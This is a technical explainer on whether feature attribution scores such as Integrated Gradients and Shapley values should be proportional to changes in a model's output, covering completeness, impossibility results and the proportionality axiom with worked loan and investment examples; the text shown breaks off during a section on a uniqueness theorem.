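# Proportionality in feature attribution: should attribution scores match changes in a model's output?

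## Attribution scores and what they are compared with

Feature attribution methods explain single outputs of a machine-learning model. Given the model and one input, a method returns a number for every feature of that input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each line of a loan application. The number represents the feature's contribution to the output. Doctors can use such scores to see which spots on a retinal image led to a network's diagnosis. Researchers now compute them for language models too. For example, *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, covers gradient-based scores for seven models in six languages.

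Proportionality requires the sizes of attribution scores, not only their order, to match how much the model's output changes when the features change. If one feature scores twice as high as another, changing the first should have about twice the effect. Researchers have defined this requirement precisely in several ways, and those definitions conflict on most models, even though the loose version is hard to reject.

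### Model, input and baseline

Let f be the model and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input to explain. The output f(x) is a single number, such as a classifier's score or probability for one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to f(x) relative to a second input x′, the baseline.

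Loan decisions are a standard illustration, also used in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). Suppose a bank's model uses income, years in the current job and existing debt. It returns 0.80 for one applicant and 0.50 for a reference applicant, the baseline. An attribution might then give +0.25 to income, +0.10 to years in the job and −0.05 to debt. These scores apply only to this applicant, and another applicant may get quite different ones with the same model.

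People assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence, but most models can't take a blank field as input, so a baseline value must replace the missing one. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, though they acknowledge that an image of pure noise also contains no objects. The choice of baseline remains a problem for anyone who wants to check the scores.

Removal means replacing a feature's value with such a stand-in, usually its baseline value. The output change is the difference between f(x) and the output on the altered input, so it depends on which alteration is made. In the loan example, one would get four different answers by replacing the income alone, replacing income and job together, replacing all three values (which gives 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30), or raising the income by one dollar. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding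 of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how the output changed. The resulting map of scores depended on the size of the squares, and only the larger ones brought out the main subject of the picture.

### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output at x:

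gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

The partial derivative of the output with respect to feature i is the change in output per unit change in that feature, for a very small change with the other features held fixed. It doesn't require a baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the value of the feature:

(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate extends the slope at x in a straight line to the origin, which treats the model as linear between the two points. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) conclude from this that gradient times input has an implicit baseline of all zeros.

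Occlusion skips the estimate and runs the model again with one feature removed:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

This costs one extra run per feature, which becomes slow for large images.

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, averages the slope over a whole journey. One moves from the baseline to the input along a straight line, takes the partial derivative at each point, averages, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

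IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps comes within about 5% of the integral. Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion, like IG, equals the change in feature i times an average slope. But occlusion changes only feature i and keeps the others at their values in x, whereas IG changes all features together.

Baseline Shapley comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a shared cost among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their values in x one at a time, and note how far the output jumps at each switch. The jump for a given feature may depend on which others have already switched, so the method averages over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the features in a set S have their values from x and all others have their values from x′, then

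baseline Shapleyᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is simply the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three loan features have six orders. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so users have to sample.

Two more methods matter for the experiments. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017) compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, so that the scores add up to the difference in output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output itself and distributes it backwards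 layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its weighted activation. The most common version of LRP reduces to gradient times input on networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged.

### Order and size

Attribution scores can convey the order of features by importance and how much more one feature mattered than another. If income scores +0.25 and job scores +0.10 in a loan decision, the order shows that income mattered more, and the sizes show that it mattered two and a half times as much. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, sort the existing criteria for attribution into "ordering" and "proportionality", where proportionality concerns size. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, draw a related distinction between a score's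 sign, which should agree with the direction of the feature's effect, and its magnitude, which should agree with the amount.

Much of the testing in this field uses only the order of the scores. A common test removes pixels from the highest score downwards and tracks how fast the output falls, so two methods with the same ranking get the same result however different their scores are. Even authors who ask for proportionality sometimes measure something weaker. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if the feature's value were unknown, but its metric is Spearman's correlation, which compares only ranks. If the true imprecisions for three features were 3, 2 and 1, scores of 100, 2 and 1 would get a perfect mark.

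Someone who wants to know where to look in a photograph needs little more than a ranking, but people also read attribution scores as amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, explain a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. They report that pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. They also mention models that estimate insurance premiums, where the output is an amount of money. Testing only the ranking of scores cannot show that a feature accounts for a given percentage of a premium.

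### A linear example

Wang and colleagues use the small model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂, at the input (1, 1), to show what a ranking of features leaves out. With (0, 0) as the baseline, removing both features lowers the output from 3 to 0. Removing x₁ alone lowers it by 2, and removing x₂ alone lowers it by 1.

All the methods with formulas above return (2, 1). The partial derivatives are 2 and 1 everywhere, and multiplying them by inputs of 1 doesn't change them. Occlusion gives the output changes just computed for the two single removals. For IG, the slope for x₁ is 2 at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so multiplying its average by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives 2. The same calculation gives 1 for x₂. For baseline Shapley, the output goes from 0 to 2 to 3 if x₁ switches first and from 0 to 1 to 3 if x₂ switches first, so x₁ adds 2 and x₂ adds 1 in both orders.

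A method that returned (50, 1) would rank the features correctly and so pass any test of order. But it would overstate the weight of x₁ relative to x₂ by a factor of 25, because every way of measuring the effects in this model gives a ratio of 2:1.

That confidence comes from linearity. In any model of the form f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, moving feature i from its baseline value to its input value adds wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to the output whatever values the other features have, so there are no interactions between features. The gradient with respect to feature i is also wᵢ at every point. IG averages over a path and baseline Shapley averages over feature orders, but the terms in each average are all equal, so both methods must give the same scores as occlusion.

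Two of the methods agree with the others only because of the baseline and inputs chosen. Gradient times input matches them only when the baseline is zero. If the baseline is (0, 1), occlusion, IG and baseline Shapley all give (2, 0), because x₂ no longer differs from its baseline value, but gradient times input still gives (2, 1). The plain gradient matched only because both inputs equalled 1. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two gradient scores with a model that predicts total capital in ten years from two investments, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the total is $115,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is larger for the second investment, whereas gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), which is larger for the first. Both are correct. The gradient, which they call a local score, shows where the next dollar would add most,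 while the product, which they call a global score, shows how much each investment contributes to the total. So even for a linear model, what the scores should be proportional to depends on whether they are meant to measure the effect of changing an input slightly or of removing it.

When the model is nonlinear, the global methods also give different scores from one another. The table compares the linear example with two nonlinear functions, all with baseline (0, 0). The function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller input, comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. The function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) describes a small saturated network from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. Its output rises with the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1 and then stays flat.

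| | 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change from removing both features | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient × input | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| IG | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Baseline Shapley | (2, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

In the middle column, x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line, so IG gives it all the credit. Baseline Shapley splits the credit evenly, because the output rises only when the second feature switches, and each feature switches second in half of the orders. Occlusion gives 1 to both, since removing either one brings the output down to 0, so its scores add up to twice the actual change. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose own method is IG, concede that a preference between the IG and Baseline Shapley answers is "somewhat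 subjective". In the last column, either input is enough without the other, so removing one changes nothing. Occlusion therefore gives both features 0, although together they raised the output by 1.

All of these rows are calculated correctly. The gradient describes small changes, occlusion describes single removals, and IG and baseline Shapley account for the whole change in output from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues say the problem is too few degrees of freedom, because one number per feature is not enough to record how features act in combination. With two features, there are already three possible removals (either one, or both) and only two scores to match them.

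### Five readings of "proportional"

Anyone who requires scores to be proportional to output changes must therefore specify which changes, and how the scores should relate to them. The literature contains five exact versions of this requirement.

- Completeness, also called efficiency, requires that the scores of all features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- The proportionality axiom, which Sundararajan and Najmi list among conditions familiar from the economics of cost sharing, requires scores proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero.
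- Local quantitative faithfulness, from Potyka and colleagues, requires that the scores predict the effect of small changes to the input, with an error that vanishes faster than the change.
- Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, requires for every set of n features that their scores add up to the output change when one removes that set.
- Total Proportionality for Necessity and for Sufficiency, two measures from Wang and colleagues, check whether groups of features with equal shares of the total score lead to equal outputs when one removes them from the input or adds them to the baseline.

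## Scores that add up to the total output change

Completeness comes down to a single equation:

a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

The loan scores satisfy it, since 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 equals the total change of 0.30.

### Names and reference values

The condition has at least five names, because researchers came to it from different directions. Each name usually comes with a slightly different equation, in which a different value is subtracted from f(x).

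The term "efficiency" comes from cooperative game theory. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives the original definitions. A game assigns a value to every set of players, with zero for the empty set. A division is efficient if the players' shares sum to the value of the whole group. A model's output is seldom zero when all features are at their baseline values, so treating the model as a game requires subtracting f(x′) from every output. Efficiency and completeness are then the same equation.

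"Local accuracy" is the term that Lundberg and Lee used in 2017 when they introduced SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. Their equation has an extra term:

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x)

Here φ₀ is the output when all features are absent. If absence means a single baseline input, φ₀ is f(x′). But SHAP users often define absence by averaging over many reference inputs, and then φ₀ is an average output that the model may not produce for any actual input. Leaving out φ₀ causes confusion. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* lists local accuracy and efficiency as two separate properties of SHAP. Scores sum to the output under the first and to the output minus its expected value under the second. Both could hold only if the expected output were zero.

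DeepLIFT's version, "summation-to-delta", requires the contributions to each neuron to add up to its activation minus its activation on the reference input. For the output neuron, this is completeness with the reference input as the baseline.

The version in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), called "relevance conservation", differs more. LRP aims to keep the sum of the scores constant from layer to layer, so the feature scores should add up to the whole output f(x). LRP subtracts nothing from f(x), so the implied reference value is zero, even if no input produces that output.

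This matters when a network has bias terms, the constants it adds to its weighted sums. For example, a single neuron that computes f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 outputs 4 at the input (1, 1). If all of this output is divided between the two features in proportion to their weighted activations of 2 and 1, they get 8/3 and 4/3, and relevance is conserved. If the bias is assigned its own share of 1, the features get 2 and 1. These scores sum to 3, which violates conservation but equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), so they are complete for a baseline of zero.

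| Name | Where it comes from | What the feature scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | IG | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Efficiency | Cooperative games | Value of the full group, with the empty group at zero |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | f(x) − φ₀, where φ₀ is the output with all features absent |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | Output minus the output on the reference input |
| Relevance conservation | LRP | f(x) |

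These choices can change the total a lot. Suppose the bank's model returns 0.62 on average over all applicants. The same applicant's feature scores must sum to 0.30 against the reference applicant, 0.18 against the average, or 0.80 under conservation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for most deep networks one can pick a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. With such a baseline, completeness and conservation require nearly the same total.

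### Why IG and baseline Shapley are complete

For IG, the proof follows the output along the straight line from baseline to input. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the input. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, each term on the right becomes the IG score of one feature. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

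This is a case of the fundamental theorem for line integrals: the integral of a gradient along a path depends only on the path's endpoints. The argument therefore also holds for paths that aren't straight. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), consider a path from (0, 0) that first raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 3. The output stays at 0 during the first leg and rises to 1 during the second, so the scores are (0, 1). The straight path gives (1, 0). Both pairs are complete, but they give all the credit to different features.

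The proof needs the partial derivatives to exist along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, which is too weak. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function isn't differentiable where x₁ = x₂, and the straight path from the baseline to the input lies entirely on that line, so IG is undefined.

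Software will return scores anyway. If a program computes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where ReLU is the rectified linear unit, it needs a convention for the slope of ReLU at exactly zero. With a slope of s, the IG scores are (s, 1 − s). They add up to 1 for every s, as completeness requires, but the split between the two features depends entirely on this arbitrary convention.

Baseline Shapley needs no calculus. Suppose one switches the three loan features to the applicant's values in the order income, job, debt. The jumps in the output are

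[v(income) − v(∅)] + [v(income, job) − v(income)] + [v(income, job, debt) − v(income, job)]

Every intermediate output appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and the sum is v(income, job, debt) − v(∅), or f(x) − f(x′). This holds for any order of the features. Baseline Shapley averages each feature's score over all orders, so its scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′).

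### Using the sum to check a computation

Completeness provides a quick check of whether the finite sum approximating the IG integral has enough points. The user compares the sum of the computed scores with f(x) − f(x′), which takes only two model runs to calculate, and adds points if the gap is too large.

For the saturating function min(x₁ + x₂, 1), at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each partial derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the exact scores are (½, ½). Of five equally spaced points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two fall on the first half, so the computed scores are (0.4, 0.4). They sum to 0.8, which is 20% less than the true change of 1. With 101 points, the gap shrinks to about 1%.

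A large gap therefore proves that something is wrong, but individual scores can also be wrong when the gap is small, because their errors can cancel. For the function min(2x₁, 1) − min(2x₂, 1), with the same input and baseline, the exact IG scores are (1, −1). The same five points give (0.8, −0.8). Both scores are 20% off, but they still sum to exactly 0, which is the output change.

The test can't detect sampling error in baseline Shapley, because the scores from each sampled order add up to exactly the right total. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), a single order might give scores of (0, 1) instead of the correct (½, ½), but both pairs add up to 1.

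### A unit and a sign

Completeness also gives the numbers a meaning that gradients and rankings lack. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that it grounds both the magnitude and the sign of a score. A score of +0.25 for income means that income contributed 0.25 output units to the rise from the baseline output to the applicant's output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a "sanity check" that the method accounts for the output reasonably comprehensively, and they think it matters most when people use the output's numeric value and not just the top label.

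*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, which applies attribution methods to optimization problems, defends the condition on similar grounds. With completeness, a reader can interpret the scores for one input without computing scores for other inputs for comparison. For example, a complete score of 40 is large if the output rose by 50, whereas a gradient times input of 40 could be large or small.

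One still has to choose the unit in which to measure the output. The loan model's change of 0.30 is a change in probability. Many classifiers compute log-odds just before the probability, and measured in log-odds, the same change is from 0 to about 1.39. Scores for the two versions have different totals, and with a nonlinear model their ratios can differ too.

If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the other features get zero, completeness determines every score, because the changed feature must receive the whole output change. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 and is flat by the time x reaches 2, so the gradient there is 0, but completeness requires a score of 1. When two or more features change, completeness still gives only one equation, so the scores of n changed features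 can vary in n − 1 independent ways.

### How little the total fixes

The simplest complete method ignores the features altogether and gives each of them the same score:

aᵢ = (f(x) − f(x′)) / n

This equal split keeps the sum correct even when the individual scores are wrong. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), it returns (1.5, 1.5), while every sensible measure gives (2, 1). For a photograph, it returns a uniform grey map. It would also give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

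Rescaling is a more general trick. Take any scores s₁, …, sₙ whose sum T is not zero, from any source, and multiply them all by the same factor:

aᵢ = sᵢ · (f(x) − f(x′)) / T

Rescaling the misleading scores (50, 1) from the linear example so that they add up to the output change of 3 gives about (2.94, 0.06). The new scores are complete, but their ratio is still 50 to 1. Random scores could be made complete in the same way.

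So completeness does not constrain shares. A feature's share is its score divided by the total, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so the share stays the same. If someone reports that a group of features accounts for 46% of a prediction, the method's completeness supports only the claim that all the percentages add up to 100, not the 46% figure itself.

Rescaling can also flip the sign of every score, which happens if the raw scores sum to a negative number while the output rose. Large scores can cancel in a complete attribution, as with (100, −97) for the linear example, where the second score is negative although both features raise the output. Shares are hard to interpret in such cases, since x₁'s share is over 3,000% of the total. They are undefined when the input and the baseline have the same output, because the total is zero.

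Two reasonable methods can also agree on the total but divide it differently. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two ways of averaging over missing features in Shapley values. The interventional method draws the values of missing features from the reference data regardless of the features that are present. The conditional method draws them only from cases that match the present features. Suppose two features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. At (1, 1) the output is ½ above its average. The interventional scores are (½, 0), because x₂ has no effect on the model's output. The conditional scores are (¼, ¼), because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁. Both pairs add up to ½, so completeness can't determine which is better. That depends on whether one wants to explain the model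 or the data.

Picking out a single division requires further axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is unique under four different lists of conditions. Completeness appears explicitly in two of those lists, each time with at least three other axioms. One of their conditions, non-decreasing positivity, excludes (100, −97) because it forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values.

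### An impossibility theorem

Completeness also faces a more serious objection than being too weak. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity, another common condition, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses their scores to infer how a model behaves. The paper's 2022 preprint names IG and SHAP as examples.

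In the theorem, the reader of an attribution is testing a hypothesis. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. The applicant sees the scores but not the model's inner workings, and answers by some rule. The rule's sensitivity is its worst-case probability, over all models in the class under consideration, of answering "raise" when that is true. Its specificity is the corresponding probability for "lower". A person who ignores the scores and answers "raise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule based on the scores can make this sum greater than 1.

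An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and there are two models. Model A returns x. Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase from x = 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, if each continues along its last slope. A rule that uses only the score to predict the effect of this increase must treat the two models alike. If it predicts a higher output with probability p for A, it does the same for B, so its sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1.

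Linearity extends this argument to many features. The proof needs a strong form of it: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP with independent features meet this condition. Replacing model A with model B inside a larger sum then leaves every score unchanged. Ordinary linearity, which requires only that the scores for a weighted sum of models be the weighted sum of their scores, is too weak. For example, a method could give x₁ its gradient and x₂ the rest of the total. This method would be complete and linear in the ordinary sense, but it would reveal the local effect of x₁ perfectly.

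The model class must include pairs like A and B, so its models must be able to behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks can easily do this. Linear models can't, and dividing a feature's complete IG score by its distance from the baseline gives exactly the model's slope for that feature. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region the question is about, so that the model has room to compensate.

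Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person asks what to change to get a different decision. Another is the search for spurious features, which a model uses although it shouldn't. A score of zero can mislead here, because a function that rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from baseline to input gets a complete score of 0, the same as a function that ignores x. In experiments with trained networks, IG and SHAP often did little better than guessing on such tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task first and then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can do better than more complex attribution methods. The loan applicant, for example, could enter a higher income and see the result.

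The theorem is about what users can't learn from complete and linear scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it instead as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but IG and baseline Shapley are both complete and linear. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless on average. A user who knows that a model is nearly linear between baseline and input can learn a lot from them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but is about rankings of strongly correlated features, and "complete" in its title describes a ranking, not a sum.

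Defenders of completeness can reasonably reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that completeness accounts for the difference between two outputs, f(x) and f(x′), not for what happens just beyond x. In the example, x moved the output from 0 to 1 in both models, so a score of 1 is correct for both, though it doesn't measure the slope at x = 1. Someone who cares about small changes can also choose a closer baseline. With a baseline of 0.9, the feature scores 0.1 in model A and −0.2 in model B, which clearly distinguishes the two models.

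This seems right as a defence of the equation. But loan applicants who read that income contributed +0.25 will naturally take it as advice to earn more, and on this defence the score can't support that advice. The contrast also fixes only the total, so when there are several features, each score depends on what the model does at points other than the baseline and the input.

### Completeness in recent methods

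Newer methods still tend to keep completeness, sometimes by giving up other conditions. *GRALIS* (2026) combines Shapley-style groups of features with gradients. It proves exact completeness for an abstract form of the method, where completeness follows directly from a constraint in the definition. The theorem assumes that all features share one set of terms, but the practical algorithm uses a separate set for each feature, so exact completeness no longer follows and the sum needs a correction. The correction is zero when the model is affine (linear plus a constant), a case where nearly all methods agree.

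*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same total as integrated gradients (IG) but divides it differently among the features. The method is for data in which some features cause others, such as a regulator gene that controls a target gene. Suppose the model returns x₂ and ignores x₁, but in the world x₂ equals 0.6 times x₁ plus a remainder. Both features go from 0 to 1. IG gives scores of (0, 1). Causal IG applies the chain rule to the link between the features and credits x₁ with the part of x₂ that it causes, which gives (0.6, 0.4). Both pairs sum to 1, but Causal IG violates the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that the model doesn't use.

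Michiels and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data by comparing its scores with known causal effects. A feature's effect is the change in the expected output when one sets that feature to its input value instead of its baseline value. They note that these effects need not be complete. In the small example, setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected output by 0.6, and setting x₂ to 1 raises it by 1. The effects sum to 1.6, but the output rose by only 1, because part of the effect of x₂ is also counted in the effect of x₁. No complete method can match both effects, so they compared only the rankings, and their method did best in the synthetic benchmark. However, the fixed total can also change the ranking. In the small example x₂ has the larger effect, but if x₁ is given 0.6, only 0.4 is left for x₂, and x₁ ranks first.

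## Shares proportional to the amounts put in

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how to divide it among the features. The proportionality axiom fixes the division, but it applies directly to just one narrow kind of model, where the output depends only on the sum of the features.

### Pooled money

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the axiom as follows. Suppose the baseline is zero and there is a function G such that, for every input x,

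f(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ)

Then there must be a number c such that, for every feature i,

aᵢ = c · xᵢ

The number c may differ between models and between inputs, but it must be the same for all features of one input. A feature with twice the value of another therefore gets twice the score. "Proportional" here means proportional to the input values, and the definition doesn't involve changes in the model's output.

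The condition comes from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide a joint cost or profit among the people who contributed to it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example of investors pooling their money. Suppose Anna puts $1,000 and Ben $2,000 into a fund whose return depends only on the total. Nobody can tell Anna's dollars from Ben's, so Ben should get twice Anna's payout. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take the axiom from *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* by Friedman and Moulin (1999). They report that Billera and Heath had already used proportionality in 1982 to single out one cost-sharing rule, the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974. IG is that rule applied to machine-learning models.

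IG satisfies the axiom because a function of the sum has the same slope for every feature. Write s for the sum of the features, so that f(x) = G(s) and every partial derivative equals G′(s). At a fraction α of the way from zero to x, the sum is αs, so

IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ G′(αs) dα = xᵢ · (G(s) − G(0)) / s

The factor after xᵢ is the average slope of G between 0 and s, and it is the same for all features. (If positive and negative values cancel so that s = 0, the integral is simply G′(0), and the scores are still proportional to the values.)

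Completeness requires the scores to add up to G(s) − G(0). If the scores are c · xᵢ and s ≠ 0, then c must be (G(s) − G(0)) / s, which is the same factor as in IG. So for functions of the sum, every complete method that satisfies the axiom gives the same scores as IG, unless s = 0.

### A fund with a threshold

Baseline Shapley is complete but violates the axiom. Suppose the fund earns nothing on its first $2,000 and one dollar on every dollar after that. In thousands of dollars, G(s) = max(s − 2, 0). Anna puts in 1 and Ben puts in 2, so the return is G(3) = 1. IG divides this return in proportion to their investments, giving (1/3, 2/3). Neither investment earns anything alone, so baseline Shapley credits the whole return to whoever comes second, and averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½).

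One argument for the equal split is that the fund would earn nothing if either investor withdrew, so Anna is as indispensable as Ben. But the equal split depends on how the investors hold their money. If Ben divides his money between two accounts of $1,000 each, there are three equal accounts, and each comes last in a third of the orders. Ben's two accounts then collect 2/3 of the return instead of 1/2, although nothing about the fund has changed. IG gives him 2/3 whether he uses one account or two.

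The best argument for the axiom starts by dividing the whole pool into single dollars. The dollars are interchangeable, so they should get equal scores, and Ben's total should be twice as large because he owns twice as many. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same idea to connect Shapley values to IG. They cut each feature's change into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. As m grows, the result approaches IG if the model is smooth.

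The division under baseline Shapley also depends on the threshold. If the fund starts to earn after $1,000 instead, Ben's money earns something on its own but Anna's doesn't. Anna then scores ½ and Ben 3/2, so her share is a quarter. With no threshold it would be a third. Under IG, her share is a third with either threshold or with none.

For pooled sums, IG and baseline Shapley both give proportional scores when G(s) = s², but they differ when G(s) = s³. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the cubic case at (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG gives (180, 36), which is exactly 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives (170, 46), or about 3.7 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG scores "a bit more principled".

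### Weighted sums and logistic regression

Few models just add up their raw features, and a sum of income in dollars and years in a job would be meaningless. A second condition, affine scale invariance, extends the axiom to weighted sums. It requires that the choice of unit and zero point for a feature not affect the scores. Suppose one replaces feature i with k · xᵢ + d, where k is not zero, in both the input and the baseline, and adjusts the model to convert the value back before using it. All scores must then stay the same.

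Temperature is the usual example. If a model receives a temperature in Fahrenheit and returns it unchanged, an input of 50°F with a baseline of 32°F has an IG score of 18. In Celsius, the input is 10, the baseline is 0, and the adjusted model is 1.8x + 32, so the IG score is still 1.8 × 10 = 18. But the gradient changes from 1 to 1.8, and gradient times input changes from 50 to 18, so both violate the condition. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because it uses only the model's outputs, which don't depend on the unit.

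Now take any model of the form

f(x) = G(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

with any baseline and with weights that aren't zero. Let zᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Each zᵢ is a rescaled and shifted version of xᵢ, it equals zero at the baseline, and the output depends only on the sum of the z's. By affine scale invariance, the scores must be the same as if the z's were the features, and by the proportionality axiom those scores are proportional to the z's. Adding completeness gives

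aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (f(x) − f(x′)) / Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

whenever the sum in the denominator isn't zero. IG gives a score of zero to a feature with zero weight, so for IG the formula covers such features as well.

Logistic regression has this form. It computes log-odds as a weighted sum and converts them to a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the bank's loan model is a logistic regression, and the differences between the reference applicant and the actual one change the log-odds by +1.155 for income, +0.462 for years in the job and −0.231 for debt. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.386, and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.80. IG multiplies each contribution by 0.30/1.386, which gives +0.25, +0.10 and −0.05, the scores from the original loan example.

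Baseline Shapley gives about +0.250, +0.097 and −0.047 for the same model. The two methods' scores are close because the S-shaped curve is almost straight between these two probabilities. They differ more when the output crosses the whole curve. Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and two features add 4 and 8, so the probability rises from 0.2% to 99.8%. IG gives the features about 0.33 and 0.66, while baseline Shapley gives them about 0.12 and 0.88. The larger contribution alone is enough to cross the steep middle of the curve, so baseline Shapley gives it most of the credit.

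The axiom has a practical advantage here. IG gives the two features shares of 1/3 and 2/3 whether the output is measured in log-odds or probability, because both outputs are functions of the same weighted sum. Baseline Shapley gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3 in log-odds but about 12% and 88% in probability, so someone who reports its percentages for a logistic regression would have to say which output they refer to.

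Even the log-odds of a deep network aren't a weighted sum of the inputs, so the axiom and the change of units together don't determine the scores. Proportionality can support the use of IG on networks only through a uniqueness theorem.

### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and Najmi claimed such a theorem in 2020. According to their corollary, IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry, plus some minor technical conditions. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

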